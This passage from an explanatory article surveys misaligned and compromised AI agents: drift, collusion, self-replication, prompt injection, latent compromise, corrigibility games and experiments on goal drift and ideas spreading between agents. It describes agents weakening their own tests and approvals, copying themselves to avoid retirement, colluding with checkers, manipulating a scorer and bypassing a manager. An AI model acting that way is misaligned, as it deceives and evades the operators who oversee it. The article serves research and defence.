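# Misaligned and compromised AI agents: drift, collusion, self-replication and the defences against them

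## What AI agents are and how they can go wrong after deployment

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to software tools, so that it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent built on the same model can book a trip, file the receipts and write to the hotel about a missing invoice. Companies now let agents run for days on systems shared with other agents, with permission to send messages, change files and spend money. Agents can go wrong in many of the ways any software can, but their behaviour can also change after deployment in ways nobody approved (drift), they can coordinate against the people who run them (collusion), and they can set up copies of themselves (self-replication). The subject became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform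 for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside research group's account of that attack.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, it becomes an agent only when other software adds at least a memory that carries information from one step to the next and tools to act with. Engineers call this software the harness, or in older texts the scaffold. The harness assembles the text that the model receives (the prompt), turns the model's output into an action and feeds the result back to the model, repeating these steps until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest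 of the vehicle.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of agent memory: the conversation the model is currently working on, stores that last for a session, long-term stores that outlast the session, and routines the agent has learned for using tools. Long-term stores need the most attention because they allow an event to change what the agent does a month later.

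Tools are the programs an agent can operate, such as an inbox, a calendar, a browser or an accounts system. Most of them require a credential, which is a password, key, token or certificate that proves an identity or grants a permission. The accounts system checks the token but not the reason for the request.

Agents are limited by sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take inside that environment without asking, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because either can fail while the other works. An agent in a secure sandbox may still delete the one folder it was entrusted with, and a cautious approval rule will not contain an agent that has escaped its sandbox.

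### A day's work

An engineering firm might use an agent to handle its travel expenses. The firm, which runs the agent, is the operator, and the company that trained the model is the developer. In the morning, the harness starts the model with its standing instructions (file receipts, flag hotel bills above the nightly cap, send no email without approval) and the notes the agent saved the evening before.

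The agent opens the shared inbox and the staff chat. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an invented sample of such material, in which lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip and an email announcing a software update arrive together, with nothing to mark which one matters. Today the agent needs to process forty photographed receipts from a trade fair. It makes a plan similar to an example in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It will transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category and submit the expense. Because there are so many receipts, the harness starts four more instances of the same model, called subagents. Each processes ten receipts, reports back and ends.

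One hotel bill is rejected because it exceeds the cap. The agent's notes don't give the cap, so it asks the office manager for permission to open the expenses policy on the shared drive. The manager agrees, and the agent finds that the cap is 180 euros and sets the bill aside for the manager to decide. In the afternoon it drafts replies to suppliers. The manager has to approve each one, and by four o'clock is clicking without reading, a habit that Anthropic also describes among users who face too many approval requests. At six the agent writes its notes for tomorrow.

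Nothing went wrong that day, but several conditions could have led to problems. The agent kept notes that persist, received messages from strangers, and had extra instances that started on demand. The person approving its actions was tired, and its credential opened the payroll folder as well as the expenses folder.

### Drift, collusion and self-replication

Drift is a change in a deployed agent's goals or conduct over time that nobody authorised. Suppose the manager lets a 190-euro hotel bill through in March, and then one of 195 euros. The agent notes that small overruns are acceptable. By May the note has shrunk to "overruns acceptable", and in July the agent files a bill for 310 euros without asking anyone. If the manager had instead raised the cap to 320 euros in writing in March, filing the same bill would have been learning, which is a large part of what memory is for. The two cases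 differ only in whether the manager approved the change.

The term "drift" covers several processes. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) describes procedural drift, in which changes to an agent's stored instructions shape its later behaviour, and goal-pursuit drift, in which an agent carries on after the operator's wishes have changed or after it has reached a point that required approval. Chu stresses that drift in the strict sense has no triggering event, so an observer would have to compare behaviour across hundreds of sessions to see it. The problem is worse when an agent can edit its own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that makes three edits, each of which might not look like a loss of control: it loosens a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool the power to change files, then switches off the approval that governed the tool.

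Collusion is coordination between agents that their operators did not sanction and that works against the operators or third parties. The engineering firm might add a second agent to check the first one's claims. If the checker starts approving every claim without reading it, and the expenses agent in return stops reporting the checker's backlog, both clear their queues but the claims go unchecked. Collusion can also harm outsiders, as when the pricing agents of two rival shops settle into keeping prices high though neither shop asked for it. Cooperation looks similar in the logs because it also involves agents exchanging messages and adjusting to one another. For example, the expenses agent may ask the calendar agent whether an engineer was in Lyon on the ninth, but the firm set the agents up to do that and it harms nobody. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025)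 describes secret collusion as a danger that inspecting agents one by one can miss, because each agent's part may look harmless in isolation.

Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself that can run without it. The expenses agent might find an email saying that the firm will retire it on Friday, and use a credential for the firm's cloud account to start a copy on a rented server. The four subagents from the morning were also instances of the same model, but the operator had planned for them, the harness tracked them and they ended with their task. It is just as routine for an operator to launch fifty more agents on a busy Monday. The number of instances is therefore a poor sign of trouble, and it is more useful to know who started them and whether anyone can stop them.

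METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a related term, rogue deployment, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Rogue deployment overlaps with self-replication, but either can happen without the other. An agent that copies itself because a researcher asked it to is not rogue, and agents already at work could escape their operator's notice without making any copies.

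### Misaligned, compromised or badly instructed

The firm discovers that its agent has emailed two hundred employees' bank details to an address outside the company. The log shows the file, the recipient, the time and the manager's click, but very different events could have produced these same entries.

Perhaps a supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions to send the list, and the agent followed them as if they had come from its operator. This is prompt injection, and it results in a compromised agent, one that an outsider has redirected to other purposes. An attacker can also compromise an agent through its memory, tools, accounts or model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Chu explains the vulnerability to prompt injection by how agents rank instructions. They should put the developer's first, then the operator's, then the user's,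 and text they merely find in their surroundings last, but most agents trust that text far more than its rank warrants.

Or perhaps there was no attack, and the task was badly specified. The finance director told the agent to give the firm's payroll bureau whatever it asked for by the end of the day, but forgot to add that bank details go only through a secure portal. When the bureau asked for bank details, the agent followed its instructions and sent them outside the portal.

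It is also possible that the agent had clear instructions and had read the rule about the portal, but sent the list anyway because its training had rewarded finishing tasks, and answering a request counts as finishing one. That agent would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer or operator did not intend, even without an outside attacker.

Sources make these distinctions differently. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) also classes actions that follow an injected instruction as misaligned. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits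 misalignment to harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, though it defines "knowingly" in a deliberately broad sense. It classes harm that the system causes without realising, such as by attaching the wrong file, as a mistake.

The firm needs to find out which it was, because the remedies have little in common. If an outsider planted the instruction, the firm must close the way in, replace any credential the attacker may have reached and search the agent's memory for anything else the attacker left there. A clearer rule about the portal would not help much, because injected text could still lead the agent to break it. If the finance director's instruction was at fault, a new sentence in the prompt may be enough to fix the problem. Misalignment is the hardest to fix because the agent already had the rule. The operator can take away the agent's access, but the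 tendency is in the model, which only the developer can retrain.

A company that misjudges why a model misbehaved may choose a fix that doesn't work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models act as they do, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, say because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will have a false sense of safety.

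An agent's behaviour alone does not show why it acted, because many motives can lead to the same action, as *Model Incrimination* also argues. An investigator can read the reasoning that the model wrote out before it acted, or rerun the episode with one detail changed, such as removing the invoice. Some cases remain unclear even then. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, and acknowledges that the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is blurred. People outside the firm have even less evidence. An employee whose bank details leaked can see the consequence but, like such victims generally, has no local evidence of whose agent caused it (*Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026).

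More than one of these explanations can be true at once. At the engineering firm, an injected instruction would have achieved nothing if nobody had given an expenses agent access to the payroll folder.

### Capability, propensity and threat models

An agent's ability to do something is distinct from its tendency to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. For example, an agent may be able to copy itself to another server but never attempt it in years of service. Another may attempt it often and fail each time because it lacks a password, but could succeed if it found one.

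The distinction between capability and propensity determines what a test can show. When researchers instruct an agent to copy itself and it succeeds, they have measured a capability. To measure propensity, they have to leave the choice to the agent, in conditions close enough to real work that the result applies there too. Asking the model what it would do is easier, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that it works, because a model answering "no" to a two-paragraph scenario about self-copying is in a very different position from an agent with a file system, a cloud account and six hours of office messages to read. METR also considers opportunity, borrowing the detective's terms "means, motive and opportunity". Means correspond roughly to capability and motive to propensity, while opportunity depends on the safeguards around the agent.

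A threat model combines these elements to describe a particular danger: who acts, with what access, towards what end and against which safeguards. At the engineering firm, for example, a stranger who can email the firm but cannot log in might want the staff's bank details, and face a filter on incoming mail and a manager who approves outgoing mail. If the actor is instead the agent itself, it is already inside and holds the credentials, so the filter is irrelevant and only the manager's approval remains. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend planning for a misaligned system as security staff plan for an untrusted insider. If two agents act together, a safeguard that relies on one to check the other relies on a participant in the scheme. Anyone who claims that a safeguard works therefore needs to specify the threat model.

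Evidence about these threats comes in four kinds: arguments, controlled experiments, investigated incidents and audits. An argument, which may be a mathematical proof, works out what follows from stated assumptions but doesn't show how often those assumptions hold. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the setting and vary one thing at a time. This can establish a cause in that setting, but not that live systems resemble it. An incident that investigators reconstruct from logs and transcripts proves that such an event can happen, but gives little indication of how often. An audit examines a company's agents, records and safeguards over a stated period, and is limited by what the company agrees to show. METR, for example, let participating companies withdraw from its assessment of early 2026 without any public notice.

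## Threat models on paper: what theory predicts about groups of agents

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but agents increasingly work alongside each other. Theorists have therefore asked what can go wrong in a group of agents that have each passed their own tests. The broadest survey of the answers is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

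### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Agents that share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it miscoordinate. Agents with different goals are in conflict when another possible outcome would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition or independent checks.

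Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them is hostile. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. To illustrate conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

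The report also names seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A seller's agent hides a fault from a buyer's agent |
| Network effects | Small errors or changes spread through connections | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, correct answers to factual questions fell from about 96% to under 60% |
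| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad conduct | Companies keep the agent that bargains most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two pricing bots drove a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
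| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Termites build a mound that no single termite could |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new ways to attack | One compromised agent passes malicious instructions to the next |

Schroeder de Witt proposes multi-agent security as a separate research field, covering threats that arise or grow when agents interact, whether by exchanging messages or by changing the same files. Conventional security relies on rigid protocols, in which a program can reject any message that breaks the format. Agents are useful partly because they can discuss anything in ordinary language, so a designer cannot list the acceptable messages in advance. Restricting what agents can say to each other makes the group safer but less able to do its work.

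### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Many safety properties do not compose, meaning that they can hold for each agent but fail for the group. Suppose the engineering firm has five agents and lets each spend up to 1,000 euros a day from an account holding 3,000. The group can overdraw the account even if every agent obeys its limit. Some properties do compose. For example, if no agent can obtain access to the payroll folder, no combination of them can open it.

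Chu argues that harm can come from a combination of actions that the operator authorised one by one, and that a safeguard watching one part of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another part. A filter on the firm's incoming mail, for instance, does not check what one agent writes into another's memory.

Combining models can also get around a model's refusals. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues divided a harmful programming task between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one with fewer limits. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. A person divided the work, so the experiment concerns misuse, but it shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

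Aligning each agent does not guarantee an aligned group either. If two companies want incompatible things, agents that serve them faithfully will still clash. The report's boldest claim, that a group could acquire a goal of its own, has the weakest evidence. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative and knew of no case among advanced AI agents in early 2025.

### The off-switch game

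The most precise result about composition concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or shut it down. It builds on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks a purchase is equally likely to gain the firm 10 euros or lose it 8. Acting at once is worth 1 euro on average. If the agent waits, a manager who knows the answer will approve only the good purchase, so waiting is worth 5 euros on average. The agent therefore waits, because it is unsure whether the purchase is good and the manager knows.

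Because real managers make mistakes, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) includes a parameter β for the manager's unreliability. The larger β is, the closer the manager's decision comes to a coin toss. The agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The paper proves that the agent is willing to wait for the manager's decision exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent therefore stops asking if it becomes too confident or considers the manager too unreliable. If σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits only when |μ| is at most 0.5.

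Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the firm receives 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times that of the second. Both agents want the firm to profit, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Each cell below gives the profit that agent 1 expects, followed by the profit that agent 2 expects.

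| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent off, each agent expects more from waiting for the manager's approval (0.49) than from launching without it (0.48), so each is corrigible by itself. If both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can now do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which the agents do not randomise. Both bypass the manager, although each would expect more if both waited.

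An agent acts here because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The waiting rule gives the same answer. If agent 2 is going to launch anyway, agent 1's launch changes the firm's profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects that change to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The rule permits waiting only if the expected change is at most 0.16, so agent 1 acts. Agent 1 had deferred because it was uncertain about the effect of its choice, and the second campaign reduced that uncertainty.

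Agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the value of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's contribution then cancels out of every comparison. This holds for any number of agents, but small departures from additivity can break it. If an agent waits and asks when the expected value of its action is below 0.5, it will ask at 0.4. A bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises its expected contribution to 0.55, and it stops asking.

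These results rest on strong assumptions. The two agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise them. A single, fallible person oversees them. If the agents knew every value for certain and the overseer never erred, waiting would always be at least as good as any other choice. The theorem proves only that some combinations of values and beliefs break corrigibility. Agrawal and colleagues add that corrigibility usually fails across many kinds of combination, but they leave most of the supporting plots to a longer version.

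Their definition is also strict. An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations whose agents respond to a cyber crisis. Each nation gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and either outcome is stable once reached. Under the definition, this group is incorrigible because the bad outcome is possible, even though the agents might settle on the good one.

### Correlated failure

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day and almost never more than 25, so a team that can repair 30 a day will cope for years. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 agents fail together three or four times a year, and none fail on the other days.

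Testing can easily miss correlated failures. Under perfect correlation, a month-long trial has a 74% chance of showing no failures. Partial correlation is dangerous too. If nine-tenths of each agent's risk is independent and a tenth comes from a shared cause, the average number of failures stays at about 10, but the whole fleet still fails about once in 1,000 days.

Hammond and colleagues expect correlation among agents because advanced models are so expensive to develop that many agents will run on a few similar ones, with overlapping training data and the same weaknesses. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents may share an environment. If a passage in a company's code base leads one agent to misbehave, it may have the same effect on every agent that reads it. Misbehaviour might also spread from agent to agent, although Anderson cites an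 experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this easy to limit at present.

Correlated mistakes also weaken checking. Suppose the expenses agent overlooks one bad claim in 100, and so does the agent that checks its work. If their mistakes are independent, one bad claim in 10,000 gets past both. If both run on the same model and overlook the same claims, one in 100 still does. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family.

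### Agents as insiders

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies the comparison between a misaligned agent and an untrusted insider to groups of agents. It describes "emergent insider threats", in which an agent attacks others in its own system because their goals compete or differ slightly, even though no outsider has compromised it. For example, an agent whose work must pass inspection might attack the inspecting agent.

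In a small example, Hammond and colleagues asked a model to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another model, and never when it believed people would do the scoring. The researchers had first trained it on 120 invented documents describing such manipulation, so the 4% doesn't indicate how often ordinary models would try this. The result does show that a model can use such knowledge without being told to.

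Agents differ from employees in several ways that weaken the comparison. When a company installs a model with a bad tendency, every instance has it, whereas a disloyal accountant is only one person. Asking a second employee to countersign helps because people differ, but two instances of one model may not. Employees also have salaries, careers and liberty to lose, and nobody has shown that an agent responds to comparable deterrents. Vetting assumes a fairly stable character, but Anderson argues that an agent can be dangerous because of goals it has only in some situations. Some differences favour the defender, who can rerun an agent's day or restore the agent to last week's state.

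### Latent compromise

An outsider may also compromise agents long before they do any harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses such an attack as a chain of conditions. A hidden rule must reach many agents, either before release, later through something they store, or by passing between them. It must lie dormant through ordinary use until something activates it. The agents must have the authority to do harm and targets within reach, and the operator's means of recovery must fail.

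No condition is catastrophic by itself. An agent with a hidden rule cannot delete files without permission, and a company with protected backups can recover from a deletion. But different people may create these conditions months apart. Blocking one route leaves the others open. For example, inspecting a model before release will not reveal what someone adds to its memory afterwards. Research has paid little attention to such slow threats. In Chu's survey of 116 papers, only 6.3% of the entries concerned slow or delayed threats to groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance, and no benchmark tested threats that build up across sessions.

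Matsuoka also shows why measuring spread within one type of agent can mislead. Suppose each compromised mail agent compromises on average 0.5 other mail agents and 0.6 coding agents, and each compromised coding agent compromises 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 mail agents. Spread within either type alone would die out, because 0.5 is below one. But across both types, each compromised agent compromises 1.1 others on average, so the number of compromised agents grows. Matsuoka's own example also uses invented rates. Its growth factor is 1.092, and isolation and limits on stored instructions reduce it to 0.381.

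Experiments have demonstrated the conditions separately, often with high success rates, but Matsuoka found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of an event that combined them all. Multiplying success rates from different experiments would not reliably estimate the risk of the whole chain, because the experiments used different models, permissions and settings.

### Rogue replication

In November 2024 METR published a threat model of agents that survive outside any company's control. A model first leaves its developer's control through theft, a leak, open release or its own escape. Its instances then earn money, perhaps by fraud, and buy computing power to run more copies. Finally, the copies hide or spread out so that the authorities cannot shut them all down.

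METR found no decisive barrier to this sequence, meaning that none of the obstacles it examined looked certain to stop capable agents. It did not show that agents would attempt the sequence or complete it. Later experiments have measured parts of it, including the copying. METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority because it was unclear how much self-sustaining agents would add to the harm people could do with the same models. As 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains, METR's 2026 assessment focused instead on rogue deployments inside AI companies, where agents would not have to earn money for computing power.

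A "Rogue Replication Timeline" for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had the first rogue agents appearing in mid-2026 and multiplying to about 100,000 by November, with 70% of them devoted to making money. The prominent incidents of summer 2026 differed from this scenario. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in their developer's own tests, rather than earning money to sustain themselves.

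### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and offers three mechanisms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. And when operators shut groups down or accidents break them up, the groups with the most persistent goals are most likely to survive.

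Anderson concedes that the Hugging Face attack gives this argument mixed support. The agents mostly looked for one another after getting stuck, which fits the account of recruitment, but they were stuck on a test, and a hard task is not the same as an ambitious goal. The evidence on spreading goes against the argument, since the group kept seeking the answers to its test and developed no larger aim. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again, which is evidence of persistence but not of an ambitious goal.

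The argument is weakest in its step from persistence to ambition. A more ambitious group would need more machines, money and messages, which would make it easier for operators to notice. Shutting down the groups they notice might therefore leave the modest ones running. Anderson expects the mechanisms to strengthen as agents improve, because agents will then need help only with very ambitious goals. But it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to pass them on.

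### What theory can establish without data

The advertising agents are a counterexample to the rule that deferential agents always form a deferential group, so an operator cannot rely on that rule, whatever a survey of real agents finds. Proofs can also guide design. If the value of the agents' combined actions is just the sum of each action's value, a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible, which gives a designer a reason to keep their tasks separate.

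Results about corrigibility are sensitive to their assumptions even for a single agent, so they are useful only to the extent that those assumptions are realistic. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines an agent that learns what a person wants while trying to help. The agent is corrigible if the game happens once, the person is rational and giving feedback carries no penalty, but minor changes to these conditions can make it incorrigible. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, find that agents generally ask for help more often when they are less certain which game they are playing. However, an agent that expects the person always to pick the worst option never asks, no matter how uncertain it is.

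EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* recommends using models to find the uncertainties that would reverse a prediction. In Matsuoka's calculation, the prediction reverses when the growth factor passes 1, so researchers need to measure how often one compromised agent compromises another, including agents of a different type.

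## Experiments on drift: how agents' behaviour changes over time

Researchers have begun to measure how behaviour spreads between agents and how an agent's behaviour changes when it works alone. They usually give an agent a goal, expose it to some influence and record how far its behaviour departs from the goal.

### Routes by which conduct can change

An agent's behaviour can change over a long task even if nobody alters the agent. At every step the model reads its context, which contains its instructions and a record of what has happened since. After an agent has processed two hundred expense claims, for example, its context holds the operator's few lines of instructions followed by a long record of the agent's own decisions. The model may continue the pattern in that record instead of following the instructions.

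An agent's memory carries changes in its behaviour from one task to the next. For example, the expenses agent's note about small overruns still affected its decisions months later.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace older text with a summary. If the summary omits a condition in one of the firm's rules, the agent can start breaking that rule while following its records faithfully.

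An agent can pick up a habit, a false belief or a goal from other agents' messages. Its behaviour may also change overnight when the provider updates the model, because a different model then interprets the firm's unchanged notes, tools and instructions.

### A stock-trading test

In an early experiment described in *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a portfolio for an invented investment firm. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' carbon emissions low, and the agent traded shares each quarter in a simulated market. The researchers then sent it news of competitors' success and emails from dissatisfied investors, none of which directly told it to change its goal. Each share suited either low emissions or high profits, so the researchers could score the trades automatically.

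The main score compares an agent's behaviour with and without pressure. Suppose that without pressure the agent puts 80% of its available money into shares that fit its goal, but under pressure it puts in only 60%. Its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. A second score measures failures to act, such as when the agent keeps shares it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. When given a plain statement of the goal, all four drifted over 30 quarters. Their drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from uncertainty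 about whether the other goal still mattered, since a fund can seek profit without disregarding pollution.

The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set value and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In the hardest conditions, however, it kept a few shares it should have sold.

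To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so the distance between the instructions and the decision was not the main problem. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. The agents appeared to be imitating their own past behaviour. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

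### Newer models can inherit drift

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 quarters of pressure, none of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did.

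In a further test, the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. The instructions still gave the original goal, but the context contained another model's bad trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal over the next ten quarters. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. After a longer run that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so.

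Menon and colleagues scored drift from the agent's holdings at each moment, as 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T. S is the money in shares that fit the goal, M is the money in shares that don't, and T is the total budget. A fully invested agent with 70% of its money in the right shares scores 0.3. An agent can bring this score back to zero by correcting its portfolio, whereas the main score in the earlier study accumulated over the run, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

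The takeover also resembles a model update. If a provider replaces the model behind the expenses agent, the new model reads the old one's notes, so the upgrade may not remove a bad habit. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose a run that had gone wrong and a much weaker predecessor. It also doesn't measure changes that come from the new model itself.

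Operators sometimes change an agent's instructions during a task. When the researchers switched the goal from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

A simple obedience test would not have identified the models most likely to inherit drift. When the operator's instructions and a user's message set opposite goals, only the two GPT-5 models followed the operator more often than Qwen3-235B did.

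Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Nearly all of them recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. A drift score does not measure harm, since agents here scored worse if they gave in to pressure to treat the sickest patients first.

### Ideas that spread between agents

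Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that copy themselves from one agent to another like computer viruses. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could also spread beliefs and goals by persuading one another in ordinary conversation.

In one experiment, researchers gave one agent in a team of six coding agents a belief and a drive to spread it. They had refined the agent's instructions over several rounds to make the belief spread as well as possible. Another agent counted as converted only if its final notes clearly argued for the belief. Harmless causes such as whale welfare generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could contact only one teammate,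 its belief seldom reached the others.

A second experiment tested whether an idea could outlast a conversation. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files before the next meeting. If an agent carrying the idea passes it on with probability p at each meeting, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents.

How often agents passed on an idea depended heavily on where they stored it. In tests of messages that asked agents to perform an action, agents that saved the message in a file that the harness adds to the prompt at every start passed it on in 55% of meetings. Each would need to meet about two other agents, on average, to pass it on once. Agents that saved it in another file passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would need to meet about six.

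Ideas often changed as they spread because each agent put the message into its own words. A claim about American dominance, for example, turned into a remark about the software that the agents ran on. A message could keep spreading just as well after its original content had faded. A harness that repeatedly summarises an agent's work might have a similar effect, although this experiment did not test one. Rewording could remove a harmful idea, but also an exception that makes a rule safe.

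Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread easy to stop. They added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about ideas that come with a request to pass them on. They then tried more than 150 messages on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with this warning, refining the messages over 15 rounds, and none spread past the first agent it reached. In other tests, some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message from its own files. Agents with work to do also spread messages less, mostly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on.

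Because the researchers designed these messages, the results show how vulnerable agents are to deliberate attempts to spread harmful ideas, not how often such ideas arise by themselves. The warning may work mainly because the messages contained an explicit request to pass them on, so it might not work against subtler influence.

### Influence without a visible message

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested such an influence. Language models sometimes have associations that make no sense to a person, for example between a number and an animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour a number that its model associated with lions. Each agent then sent a message to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

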